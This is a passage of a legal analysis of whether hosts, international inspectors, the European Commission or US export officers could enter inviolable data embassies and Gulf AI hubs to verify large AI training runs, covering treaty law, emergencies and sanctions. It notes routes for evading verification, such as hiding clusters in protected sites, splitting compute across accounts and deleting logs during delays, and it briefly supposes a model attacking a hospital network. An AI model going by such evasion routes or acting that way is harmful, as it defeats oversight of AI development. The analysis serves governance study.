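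The Estonian clause is also slightly wider than the consular one. It covers "emergencies", not just disasters, and approval "shall" be presumed, whereas a consulate's consent "may" be presumed. The choice of verb could matter if Estonia's representative can be reached and refuses entry. A presumption of consent normally applies when there is no time to get an answer, so an express refusal would arguably defeat it. Luxembourg could reply that "shall" leaves Estonia no power to refuse in a real emergency. There is no known ruling on the point.

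Suppose Luxembourg learns that the site is training a model that could help people make biological weapons. The text does not limit emergencies to physical ones, and the government's memorandum described the exception only as covering emergency situations. Requiring only that a danger "could" arise also sets a fairly low threshold.

But the training run of 10^26 operations described earlier would last 90 days. That leaves plenty of time to ask Estonia and wait for an answer, so the need for protective measures is hard to describe as immediate. The words "fire or other emergencies" also suggest events that resemble a fire. Arbitrators would probably read them by their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. This is the standard method, which the International Court of Justice followed in *Immunities and Criminal Proceedings (Equatorial Guinea v. France)* (2020).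 The treaty's purpose here is to guarantee Estonia a secure and inviolable site, which favours a narrow exception. A run would probably not qualify as an emergency just because the finished model might be dangerous.

Luxembourg would have a better case if a model on the site were already doing harm, for instance by breaking into a hospital's network. The danger would be immediate, and the hospital could supply evidence of it. Officials could then enter to disconnect the machines, although cutting the power or the cable outside the protected space would be quicker. The agreement doesn't expressly allow officials to cut either one, and Article 6(5) forbids restrictions on the site's communications. Still, it would be odd to forbid this if officials may presume approval to enter and switch the machines off.

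Even a lawful emergency entry would not give officials a right to inspect. The approval presumed under Article 3(2) covers only entry, and there is no emergency exception to the exemption from search in Article 3(1) or the inviolability of the archives in Article 6(2). Officials who entered to shut down a cluster would almost certainly see how many racks it had, but they could not copy its logs.

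Luxembourg might instead plead necessity, a defence that excuses a state for breaking an obligation in extreme circumstances. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The breach must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. According to the Commission's commentary, the state must establish the peril objectively. Suspicion is not enough, so Luxembourg could not plead necessity to enter and find out whether a peril exists. A government that already has proof can usually cut the power, in which case entry is not the only way to safeguard its interest.

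The exception in Saudi Arabia's draft may be wider than Luxembourg's. O'Connell reports that Saudi authorities could enter a Private Hub, which a guest state runs for itself, only to address critical threats such as fire or national emergencies. A government can declare a national emergency over a threat that is neither sudden nor physical, so an AI crisis would fit this wording more easily than Luxembourg's. Al Tamimi & Company describe the power more loosely, as a power to "intervene" in emergencies, which might include ordering a shutdown without entering. The treaty with each guest state could define the term, and a state planning to train AI in its hub would have good reason to ask for a narrow definition.

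### Misuse of the site

Article 7 of the Estonian agreement forbids any use of the premises that is incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with other rules of international law. A commercial AI cluster would probably break this rule. But Article 7 does not give Luxembourg the right to check how the site is used, or to enter if it finds a breach.

The wording closely follows Article 41(3) of the 1961 Convention, on the misuse of embassies. Arbitrators would therefore probably look at how the International Court of Justice has dealt with host states that accused an embassy of abuse.

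The leading case is the International Court of Justice's 1980 judgment in *Tehran Hostages*. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Iran's government then endorsed the occupation. Iran did not take part in the proceedings, but it wrote to the court alleging decades of American interference in Iran. The court held that such interference, even if proven, could not justify Iran's conduct. Diplomatic law has its own remedies for abuse: the host can expel diplomats, or it can break off relations and close the mission. The court repeated its description of these rules as a "self-contained régime" in a 2020 judgment. The 1980 judgment accepted that police may briefly arrest a diplomat caught committing an assault, in order to prevent the crime, but it did not extend this exception to searching buildings.

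The reasoning in the 1980 judgment fits a data embassy less well than an embassy. A host can expel a diplomat in days, but a server room has no diplomats to expel. Luxembourg's nearest equivalent is to end the agreement, which takes two years. Luxembourg could argue that the reasoning depends on the host having quick remedies, and that a treaty without them leaves more room for entry. Estonia could answer that Luxembourg agreed to that timetable. Estonia's answer seems stronger, because the drafters copied the embassy rule on misuse without adding a right of entry, and Article 3(2) shows that they could write an exception when they wanted one.

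France, the host state, won in *Equatorial Guinea v. France* because it had objected from the start. French investigators were looking into how Teodoro Nguema Obiang Mangue, who became Equatorial Guinea's vice-president, had paid for his assets in France. They searched a building at 42 avenue Foch in Paris and seized property from it. Equatorial Guinea claimed the building for its embassy. The court ruled that a state cannot impose its choice of premises on a host that objects, provided the objection is timely and neither arbitrary nor discriminatory. France had met those conditions, so the building had never become diplomatic premises and France had not breached the Convention.

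Luxembourg could not use this argument against the existing data embassy, because it provided the room, but it could if Estonia expanded into a neighbouring hall and claimed the same protection there. Luxembourg could also refuse to agree to accelerators, since Article 1 leaves the choice of equipment to the two states' authorities. But if Estonia installed them anyway, Luxembourg's officials would still not be allowed to enter the room. A host worried about AI therefore needs to object before it hands over the room.

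The case also shows that a court can protect a building while its status is still in dispute. In December 2016 the court ordered France to treat the building as if it were inviolable, and the order stood for four years, until the judges decided that the building had never been diplomatic premises. Arbitrators in a dispute about a data hall might make a similar order, which could keep Luxembourg's inspectors out until long after a training run had finished, even if Luxembourg had a winning case. The litigation continued after the 2020 judgment, and the two states were back before the court in September 2025 over property confiscated in criminal proceedings, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin* (2025).

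*Mexico v. Ecuador* may settle more directly whether misuse can excuse entry. Jorge Glas, a former vice-president of Ecuador, went to the Mexican embassy in Quito in December 2023 and later asked for asylum. By Ecuador's account, he was on temporary release from prison on health grounds after final convictions for bribery and illicit association (International Court of Justice 2024). Mexico granted him asylum, and on 5 April 2024 Ecuadorian police entered the embassy and arrested him. Mexico sued. According to Embassy News' *Violações do direito internacional*, Ecuador brought its own claim, asking the court to declare that Mexico had used the embassy in a way incompatible with a mission's functions, contrary to Article 41.

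The court has not yet decided whether the raid was lawful. In May 2024 it declined to order interim protection for Mexico's property because Ecuador's assurances meant there was no urgency (Corder, *Top UN court declines to issue preliminary orders in Mexico-Ecuador dispute*). The International Court of Justice (2024) then gave Mexico until April 2025 and Ecuador until January 2026 to file their main written arguments. Both states' claims were still before the court in June 2026 (Xinhua, *Ecuadorian president seeks to restore diplomatic ties with Mexico*, 2026), and the Mexican newspaper El Imparcial was still following the case in November (*Batalla legal de México vs Ecuador ante la Corte Internacional*, 2026). After the Tehran judgment, Ecuador would have difficulty persuading the judges that misuse entitled its police to enter.

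Glas, whom Ecuador entered the embassy to seize, is nevertheless still in prison, and an Ecuadorian judge, Enma Tapia, backed the ruling that his detention was legal, according to El Imparcial's *Jueza que avaló la entrada de policías a la embajada de México* (2026). A host state that raided a data embassy might similarly keep what it gained from an unlawful entry. If it copied the logs, it would know what the cluster had been computing, even if a tribunal ruled against it years later.

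The deterrent to forced entry is the damage it would do to relations between the two governments. Mexico and Ecuador severed relations over Ecuador's raid on the Mexican embassy, and Ecuador's president was still hoping to restore them more than two years later. Luxembourg would also risk its reputation as a host, because a raid on one guest's servers would give every other guest a reason to leave. The Luxembourg government's memorandum presented the Estonian site as part of a strategy to make the country a centre of digital trust for Europe and perhaps the world.

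### Countermeasures

When one state breaks an obligation to another, general international law sometimes lets the injured state take a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make the first state comply. If Estonia broke Article 7, Luxembourg might claim it could suspend its own duty under Article 3 and enter the room.

A host state could not enter an embassy as a countermeasure. Article 50 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility requires a state that takes countermeasures to respect the inviolability of diplomatic and consular agents, premises, archives and documents. The Commission's commentary explains that diplomats would otherwise become, in effect, resident hostages for their governments' behaviour. Two states in a dispute also need a way to talk to each other, and a raid on the embassy would damage that channel.

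It is unsettled whether the rule covers a data embassy. Luxembourg could point out that Article 50 refers to diplomatic and consular premises, and that its government says the site is not an embassy. The reasons for the rule also apply only weakly to a server room, because nobody there could be taken hostage and the two governments could still talk to each other if it closed.

Estonia could reply that the preamble places the agreement within the two countries' diplomatic relations, and that Article 6(3) gives the site's communications the same treatment as a diplomatic mission's. Rachovitsa's description of the centre as having diplomatic status would support this argument. If Estonia also kept its embassies' correspondence on the servers, it would have a strong claim that those files were protected as diplomatic archives, even if it could not claim the same for the room or the land registry.

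On the wording alone, Luxembourg probably has the better argument, but it would be of little use to an inspector. A countermeasure must aim to make the other state comply and must be reversible as far as possible. Reading a log cannot be undone, unlike cutting a network connection, which Luxembourg could later restore. Luxembourg would normally also have to call on Estonia to comply, give notice of the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, which would give Estonia time to delete the evidence. The Commission's articles let a state take urgent measures to preserve its rights without that notice, but the other conditions still apply.

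Luxembourg would also be acting at its own risk, because if Estonia turned out not to have misused the site, Luxembourg would be the one in breach of the agreement. It would therefore want convincing proof of misuse before entering, but the most convincing proof is likely to be on the servers. A milder response, such as refusing to supply more electricity until Estonia explained itself, would be easier to defend but would produce evidence only if Estonia gave way.

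### Arbitration, termination and questioning

Luxembourg's formal remedy is arbitration under Article 8. If the two states cannot settle a dispute by negotiation or another agreed method, it goes to three arbitrators, whose decision is final and binding. Each state has two months from receipt of the request to appoint one arbitrator, and those two choose a president from a third country. If any of the three has not been appointed after three months, either state can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. A state could therefore delay the formation of the tribunal for three months, about the length of the 90-day training run.

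The agreement sets no deadline for the arbitrators' decision itself. *Equatorial Guinea v. France* took four and a half years from application to judgment. Three arbitrators deciding a dispute over one server room could work much faster, but obtaining evidence within six months of the request would still be quick.

Arbitration could at least produce good evidence. The tribunal adopts its own rules of procedure, so it could presumably ask Estonia to preserve its logs, hand some of them over or admit a neutral expert. If Estonia refused, the arbitrators could draw their own conclusions from the refusal, but they could not send anyone in by force. The International Court of Justice has the same weakness. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico and Ecuador face off at the International Court of Justice* noted that the court's rulings are binding but that it has no means of enforcing them.

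Ending the agreement would give Luxembourg's inspectors almost no evidence. Either state can end it without giving a reason, but only after 24 months' notice. The protections continue during the notice period, so Estonia could finish a training run, wipe the disks and move out. Afterwards, under Article 10(4), Luxembourg may hand the archives and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If nobody can identify that person, as might happen if another country occupied Estonia, Luxembourg must protect everything as it would its own archives until a legal representative appears. Article 45 of the 1961 Convention protects embassies in a similar way. Even after the two states break off relations, the host must respect and protect the mission's premises, property and archives.

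The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties may provide a faster way out. It lets a state end or suspend a bilateral treaty if the other side commits a material breach, roughly a breach of something essential to the treaty's purpose. The state must normally give three months' notice, or less in cases of special urgency. Filling the room with a company's AI cluster might count as a material breach. But if Estonia objected, the two states would have to settle the matter peacefully, probably through arbitration. The duty to return the archives would presumably still apply, since the drafters wrote it for the period after the agreement ends.

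Saudi Arabia would keep a broader power. Its Council of Ministers could terminate an agreement "to protect the Kingdom's safety, national security, and sovereignty", according to the draft quoted by the law firm Reed Smith. O'Connell says the Council might also terminate an agreement if the kingdom no longer had diplomatic relations with the guest state. Saudi Arabia would have more grounds for complaint as well, because the draft says a Private Hub's operations must not compromise Saudi infrastructure or digital goals, according to Al Tamimi & Company. That rule might cover a cluster that strained the electricity grid.

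Under the Saudi draft, protection would again continue after a decision to terminate. For Private and Extended Hubs, the treaty with the guest state would set the transition period. For Virtual Hubs, Al Tamimi & Company says the period would be 120 days, which is longer than the 90-day run.

The threat of termination could be more useful to the host state than termination itself. Estonia could move copies of its registers to another country without much difficulty, but a company with tens of thousands of accelerators in an Extended Hub would have to find another building with enough power and cooling, and might lose months of work. To avoid that, it might well ask its government to let an inspector in. The inspector could enter within weeks, but would see only what the guest state had agreed to show.

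Luxembourg's quickest lawful way to get evidence is probably to question a technician. Police could do this outside the premises because the agreement gives individuals no immunity. The technician might know how many racks the room holds, what chips are in them, and whether a company's engineers have been visiting. Luxembourg could compare the answers with the equipment the two states had agreed on.

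Police would still need a legal basis for the interview. If Luxembourg had no law against large undeclared training runs, there might be no offence to investigate. The technician might refuse to answer or claim immunity for official acts. Asking what is in the files would be closer to searching the archives than asking how many machines there are, and the agreement does not address either kind of question. If colleagues manage the software from Tallinn, a technician who replaces failed parts in Luxembourg may not know what the machines are running.

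Estonia could make its technicians harder to question by accrediting them as staff of its diplomatic mission to Luxembourg. The International Court of Justice noted in 2020 that the host's prior approval is not generally necessary for ordinary mission staff. Luxembourg could declare the technicians *persona non grata*, which would oblige Estonia to withdraw them, but it would then lose the people it wanted to question.

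At a Saudi Private Hub, the staff immunities that Pinsent Masons found in the draft could rule out questioning staff. The position at an Extended Hub is less clear, but police might be able to question the operator's employees away from the site, where Saudi law would normally apply.

### Virtual Hubs

Saudi inspectors would face far fewer obstacles at a Virtual Hub, which can operate without a treaty. Singh reports that such a hub would lack the privileges a treaty brings. Unless the final law provided otherwise, inspectors could use the same powers there as at any other data centre in the kingdom.

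Singh reports that each provider would need prior approval and would have to keep transparent compliance records. Saudi Arabia could also make regular inspections a condition of that approval without a foreign government's consent. Under an Estonian-style agreement, it would have to negotiate them with the guest state.

An inspector could then count the accelerators, identify their type, look for undeclared ones and check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment. A visit could begin within hours if Saudi law already allowed unannounced inspections.

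Inspectors would find it harder to learn what the machines are running, because the customer's home state would have jurisdiction over the content. Saudi Arabia would still keep some power to intervene. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* describes emergency and oversight rights for cases that put national interests at risk, and O'Connell refers to a right to intervene if the kingdom's vital interests are threatened. A training run that the Saudi government considered dangerous could fit either description, even if it was not an emergency under the Luxembourg clause.

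The provider's bills might reveal a good deal before Saudi Arabia had to intervene, provided the final law did not treat billing records as customer content. A 90-day run on 32,000 H100s uses roughly 70 million chip-hours, and a customer who rented that much in three months would stand out. A careful customer could, however, spread the work over several accounts or providers. The bills also would not show whether the customer had trained a model or answered queries with one. To find out, the inspector would need the logs, which would require the help of the customer's home state unless Saudi Arabia was prepared to invoke its right to intervene.

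## Whether international inspectors could enter

Estonia and Luxembourg wrote their agreement with Luxembourg's own police and courts in mind, and it does not mention international inspectors. Article 3(2), as printed in the Chambre des Députés' *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017), bars officials "of Luxembourg" from entering without Estonia's approval. An inspector from an international AI agency is not an official of Luxembourg, so Article 3(2) would not apply. Article 3(1) might, depending on how much it prohibits by itself, because it declares the premises inviolable without specifying who is barred.

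### Whom Article 3 keeps out

On a narrow reading, Article 3 of Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg restricts only Luxembourg's authorities. Article 3(1) makes the premises "inviolable and thus exempt from search, requisition, attachment or execution". The word "thus" ties inviolability to these four acts, which are normally carried out by a host's courts and police. Article 3(2) bars only Luxembourg's officials from entering. Luxembourg's 2021 agreement with Monaco also bars officials of foreign bodies, which suggests that the Estonian ban does not cover them.

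The broad reading relies on the ordinary meaning of "inviolable", which is that nobody may enter without permission. Article 4 supports this reading because it obliges Luxembourg to protect the premises against "any intrusion", whoever the intruder is. The embassy rule on which Article 3 is modelled also supports it. Like Article 3, that rule names only the host's agents, but it would be strange if this allowed a host to invite a third country's police into an embassy.

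Luxembourg's government took the broad view in its memorandum to parliament, but the memorandum carries limited weight because one government wrote it alone, after both countries had signed the treaty. Under Article 31 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a document by one party counts as context only if the other party accepted it as related to the treaty, and there is no sign that Estonia did. Even so, Luxembourg would find it awkward to defend a reading that its own government had rejected.

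The broad reading is more convincing, and Monaco's clause may only spell out what the Estonian agreement implies. The choice between the readings is less important because Article 4 requires Luxembourg to protect the room against intrusion. Luxembourg would breach that duty if it escorted an international inspector to the door and unlocked it, even if Article 3 did not apply to the inspector.

Article 4 sets a standard of security and doesn't give Luxembourg a say in whom Estonia must admit. Luxembourg could argue otherwise, on the ground that the article requires only the protection it gives itself, so it could let AI inspectors into Estonia's room if it also let them into its own government data centres.

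Even on the narrow reading, which leaves international inspectors outside the ban, they would have no right of entry. Foreign officials cannot exercise official powers on Luxembourg's territory unless Luxembourg agrees, so inspectors would need a legal basis such as a treaty or a Luxembourg statute. A statute might bring them within the ban, because Article 3(2) also covers any person who exercises Luxembourg's public authority, and inspectors who drew their powers from a Luxembourg law would arguably fit that description.

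Under Article 3(2), Estonia's authorised representative must approve entry, so Luxembourg's permission alone is not enough. An inspectorate needs Luxembourg's consent to work in the country and Estonia's consent to enter the data embassy.

Inspectors would probably still need consent to connect to the machines remotely. In a 2024 statement on cyber operations, which CCDCOE reproduces, Austria said that it considers the computer systems in a data embassy inviolable, and that remote access to the systems in a diplomatic mission also requires express consent.

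States disagree about whether international law forbids a government to hack into computers in another country. Just Security, an online law journal, notes that Austria regards cyber-espionage, even against companies, as a possible violation of sovereignty. Canada, New Zealand and the United States have argued that international law does not regulate pure espionage. According to CCDCOE, the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to the law on cyber operations, records no agreement among its experts on whether all states or only the host state must respect diplomatic archives stored on private servers. A government that hacked into a data embassy to read its usage logs might therefore have a legal defence, but this would be spying, and the results would be difficult to present openly as evidence under an AI agreement.

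### Four combinations of parties

An AI agreement might promise inspectors access to every data centre on a party's territory or under its control. If it came after the data embassy agreement and made no exception for protected premises, inspectors' access would depend on which of the two states in the data embassy agreement had also joined the AI agreement.

Two rules in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* largely determine whether international inspectors could enter. The first, in Articles 34 and 35, is that a treaty creates no rights or obligations for a third state without its consent, and that the state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. The second, in Article 30, governs successive treaties on the same subject, and its result depends on whether the same states are party to both.

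| Who has joined the AI agreement | Who owes access | Who can refuse | Who is in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host and guest | Both | Neither, lawfully | Whichever state refuses |
| Host only | The host | The guest | The host: towards the other AI parties if inspectors stay out, towards the guest if it lets them in |
| Guest only | The guest | The host | The guest, if it promised access rather than its best efforts |
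| Neither | Nobody | Both | Nobody |

If Estonia and Luxembourg had both joined the AI agreement, their duties would not have to clash. Estonia could keep both agreements by approving the visit, and its duty to perform the AI agreement in good faith would require it to. It is harder to say whether Luxembourg could admit the inspectors if Estonia refused anyway. Under Article 30(3), when all the parties to an earlier treaty have also joined a later one, the earlier treaty applies only as far as it is compatible with the later one. Estonia's power to refuse the visit would then no longer apply.

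Estonia could argue that Article 30 doesn't apply, because it concerns treaties "relating to the same subject-matter", and one agreement is about hosting state data while the other would be about limiting AI. International lawyers disagree about how strictly to read "the same subject-matter". Some would apply Article 30 whenever a state cannot obey both treaties at once, which would cover a dispute about who may enter a single room.

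The drafters of an AI agreement could avoid the argument by stating that its inspection rights override earlier promises of inviolability. But under Article 30(2), if a treaty is expressly subject to another treaty, the other treaty prevails. A general clause preserving the parties' existing agreements, which diplomats might add without much thought, could therefore accidentally exempt every data embassy already in operation.

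Two states might also agree to set up an inviolable hub after they had already accepted AI inspections under a multilateral treaty. Article 41 lets some of the parties to such a treaty change it among themselves, but not if the change affects the other parties' rights or defeats the treaty's purpose. If inspections were the AI agreement's main safeguard, exempting a hub full of accelerators would do both, and the two states would still have to give the other parties access.

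If Estonia had joined the AI agreement but Luxembourg had not, much would depend on which places the agreement covered. Under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty normally binds each party "in respect of its entire territory". Estonia's servers are on Luxembourg's territory, so an agreement that referred only to territory would not cover them. A state could then avoid inspection by moving its accelerators to a host that had not joined. The hypothetical agreement closes this gap by also covering data centres under a party's control.

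Estonia would then have to approve the visit, but Luxembourg would have promised nothing and could refuse to let foreign inspectors work in the country. Estonia might try naming an inspector as its authorised representative. Article 2(3) of the data embassy agreement obliges Luxembourg to give that person access to the room, and the agreement doesn't limit whom Estonia may choose. Luxembourg could object that somebody who reports to an inspectorate does not represent Estonia. The inspector might also need a visa.

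If neither state had joined, the parties to the AI agreement could offer inducements but could not demand entry. The strongest inducement might be access to chips. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import advanced accelerators only if the proposed International AI Agency had certified that state's regulation. Article 34 would not prevent this, because refusing to sell chips to a state does not impose a treaty on it.

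Data embassies could weaken such a scheme. A guest state without certified regulation could place its accelerators in a host country that had it. The import would look acceptable because the chips would arrive in a certified country, but that country's regulators might be unable to enter the room that held them. Import rules would have to consider who controlled the data centre as well as where it stood.

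### A host that promises its whole territory

A host that joins alone has the worst legal position, and it might not notice the problem when it signs. Luxembourg could in good faith promise inspection of all its territory, and under Article 29 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* that promise would cover the room housing Estonia's data embassy.

Article 30(4) would not free Luxembourg from this conflict. The data embassy agreement would govern between Luxembourg and Estonia because it is the only treaty both have joined, while the AI agreement would govern between Luxembourg and that agreement's other parties. Luxembourg would remain bound by both, and Article 30(5) leaves it answerable for having made incompatible promises.

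When the inspectors arrived, Luxembourg would have to ask Estonia for approval. If Estonia refused, Luxembourg would have to break either its promise to Estonia or its promise under the AI agreement. It would probably turn the inspectors away, since overriding Estonia's refusal would alarm every other guest state. The other parties to the AI agreement could then accuse Luxembourg of a breach, but they would still not know what was in the room and would have no claim against Estonia under the agreement.

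Luxembourg could try to avoid this by ending the data embassy agreement before joining, but that takes 24 months. It could also enter a reservation, a statement exempting it from part of the treaty. Article 19 allows reservations unless the treaty prohibits them or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's purpose. A reservation for one room of state registers might be acceptable, but a Saudi reservation for every Private and Extended Hub probably would not be, because those hubs could contain many of the country's most powerful AI clusters.

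Reservations are also reciprocal under Article 21, so if Luxembourg excluded the data embassies on its territory, another party could rely on the same exclusion against Luxembourg. Other states would normally have twelve months to object, and the Convention generally treats those that don't as having accepted the reservation.

The problem grows with the number of guest states. Luxembourg would need Estonia's consent for inspectors to enter one room and Monaco's for another. A country that had signed twenty hub treaties would need twenty consents before it could give inspectors the access it had promised, and one refusal would leave part of its territory uninspected.

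### The Security Council

Only the United Nations Security Council could require a guest state to admit inspectors without that state's consent. The UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Council's binding decisions, and its Article 103 gives members' Charter obligations priority over their obligations under any other international agreement. Article 30 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* is expressly subject to Article 103.

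The International Court of Justice applied this priority to a Council decision in 1992. The Council had ordered Libya to hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, while Libya claimed a right under an aviation treaty to try them itself. In a preliminary ruling, the court considered that the Council's decision prevailed. By the same reasoning, if the Council ordered Estonia and Luxembourg to admit AI inspectors, neither could rely on their data embassy agreement to refuse.

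A Council resolution that ordered states to admit inspectors would be safer than one that merely authorised the inspectors to enter, because Article 103 refers to conflicts between obligations. The Council would first have to find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It has wide discretion and has often treated the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat to the peace, but it has never made that finding about an AI training run.

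The nearest precedent is Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. A new UN commission and the International Atomic Energy Agency were to check that it did so. In August 1991, the Council adopted Resolution 707, which required Iraq to give inspectors immediate and unconditional access to any area, facility, equipment or record they wished to see. If the Council applied that wording to a data centre, it would cover both the racks and the usage logs.

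Iraq often obstructed the inspectors despite these powers. In September 1991, Iraqi forces held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not give up documents they had found. The following summer, inspectors waited outside the agriculture ministry for more than two weeks while Iraq refused them entry. In 1998 the UN Secretary-General accepted special procedures for eight presidential sites, which required diplomats to accompany the inspectors. The Council withdrew that concession in Resolution 1441 of November 2002, which gave inspectors the same access to presidential sites as to any other.

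Delays like these would undermine an inspection of a data centre more than one of most weapons facilities. Two weeks is enough time to delete logs, although removing thousands of accelerators unnoticed would be harder.

Iraq is also an imperfect precedent for data embassies. The resolutions required Iraq to open its own sites to inspectors, but did not require it to open foreign embassies in Baghdad. If the Council wanted inspectors to enter a data embassy, it would do best to name protected premises expressly and address the guest state as well as the host. Otherwise the guest could argue that the Council had not meant to set inviolability aside.

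The veto is a greater obstacle than the wording. A binding resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it. The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, are permanent members. Neither is likely to allow a compulsory inspection of its own data centres, or of a hub abroad where its companies trained their models. So the Council could realistically order access only to a state that no permanent member wanted to protect.

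### The European Commission

The European Commission already has legal powers over companies that provide large AI models. The Estonia–Luxembourg agreement leaves more room than usual for those powers, because Article 8(1) makes European Union law part of the law that governs the agreement.

The European Union's AI Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Commission can demand documents and information from them. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model through a programming interface or other technical means, and can ask for the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that do not comply. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 threshold that Belfield mentions.

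None of these powers requires an official to enter a server room, because the Act's chapter on general-purpose models relies on information requests and evaluations rather than searches of premises. The Commission has further powers over some AI systems that companies build on their own models, and EU product law can allow on-site inspections in those cases. But the Commission would usually write to the company and test the model from Brussels.

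Inviolability would be a weak defence for a company that used a protected site. The European Commission could ask a company that trained a model at an Extended Hub in Saudi Arabia for its records without entering the site. If the company answered that its logs had become a foreign state's archives, the Commission could still treat it as having failed to comply. The company would then have to get the guest state's permission to hand over the records or risk a fine and the loss of the EU market.

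Estonia's own models would be harder to inspect. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and EU law generally leaves national security to the member states. Estonia devised its data embassy to survive a war, so it could plausibly cite national security to withhold some of what was there. That argument would be weaker for a chatbot that answered citizens' tax questions.

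If the Commission did need to enter the room, its officials could not do so under the broad reading of Article 3(1) unless EU law gave them a right of entry. Such a right should prevail over Article 3(1), because the EU's Court of Justice has long held that member states cannot use agreements among themselves to escape EU law. Article 8(1) makes that easier to argue here.

The arbitrators provided for in the data embassy agreement might not be able to decide such a dispute. The EU treaties forbid member states to take disputes about EU law to any tribunal outside the EU system. In 2006 the Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had broken this rule by taking a dispute with Britain over a nuclear plant to an international tribunal, because parts of the dispute concerned EU law. Estonia and Luxembourg would risk a similar ruling if they asked three arbitrators to decide whether the Commission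 could enter.

The result would be different for Monaco's site in Luxembourg, because Monaco is not in the EU and its agreement expressly bars officials of foreign bodies. If EU law required Luxembourg to admit Commission inspectors there, Luxembourg would have to obey, but it could still be in breach of its agreement with Monaco. It would be in the same position as a host state that has joined the AI agreement when the other state has not.

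### US export-control officers

In an end-use check, a US official visits a foreign buyer of controlled American goods to see whether the goods are where they should be and whether the buyer is using them as promised. The official has no power of entry in another country, so the visit depends on the buyer's agreement and the host government's cooperation.

The US can restrict a buyer's access to American technology if the host government refuses a check. Under rules announced in October 2022, if the government prevents the check for 60 days, the US may begin placing the buyer on its Unverified List, which complicates further purchases. After another 60 days, it may begin moving the buyer to the Entity List, which means that most purchases of American technology require a licence. The US later used this procedure against several Russian companies whose government had prevented checks. It took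 a number of Chinese companies off the Unverified List after their government allowed the checks.

The US went further for data centres in October 2024, when the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) set out a programme that let approved centres receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. An operator had to agree to on-site reviews by American officials, partly to guard against the misuse or diversion of computing power. Twice a year it had to report which chips it held, how it was using them and who its customers were.

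Those reviews and reports would contain much of the information an AI inspectorate would want, but the programme had no provision for data embassies, where a guest state can separately refuse entry. The programme required the operator's agreement, and US officials also considered whether the host country had given assurances about safe and secure use. If an operator invited the Americans into Estonia's protected room in Luxembourg, Estonia could turn them away even if Luxembourg supported the visit. The operator might then lose its approval.

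The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, last updated in November 2024, also allowed an operator to move the chips within a country only to another of its own approved sites. An operator could not have moved them from an approved hall to an unapproved data embassy next door without breaking the rules. The US has since rewritten much of its policy on AI chips, so the 2024 programme is better evidence of what American officials have asked for on site than of the terms in force in December 2026.

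The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and concerns Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. Before then, US export controls did not stop a data centre from renting computing power to a customer it could not have shipped the chips to, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, had held since 2009 that they did not cover cloud computing.

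The new rule requires a licence if a data centre will supply significant computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, these would take about ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, so the rule applies to far smaller clusters than an inspectorate looking for such runs would need to inspect.

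A data centre also needs a licence if it begins supplying that much computing power to a Chinese company after its chips arrive. Linked data centres count together if they share work as a unified whole, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by putting some of the chips in a data embassy and the rest in an ordinary hall.

The November rule relies more on paperwork than on visits. According to the summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres, foreign chip foundries and exporters must investigate their customers, including who owns them. The summary does not describe a general duty to admit American officials, although the Bureau could make inspections a condition of a particular licence. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to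 continue. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, are exempt.

Some checks can take place before chips leave the United States. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security on chip sales to China requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before export. Such a test can establish what type of chip a data centre is receiving without requiring consent to enter the data centre, but it cannot establish what the chip does after it arrives.

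The US can also put pressure on the host. The Bureau will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements for chips. A country with inviolable hubs might be unable to find out whether a hub was serving Chinese companies, and the Bureau could mistake this for tolerance.

American influence over host countries would vary. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Saudi Arabia and Bahrain are in one of the restored groups, but Luxembourg is not. The US could therefore demand inspection rights in return for chips more easily in the Gulf, where the large AI hubs may be built, than in Luxembourg. Chips already delivered would keep working, though, so the main US threat after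 that would be to withhold future shipments.

Consent would be easiest to obtain if the United States were the guest state. If an American company ran an Extended Hub under a US-Saudi treaty that gave the hub a Private Hub's privileges, the US could approve visits by its own officers and refuse both Saudi inspectors and an international team. Other parties to an AI agreement would then have to rely on American reports of the officers' findings.

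## Restoring access by waiver or guest-state consent

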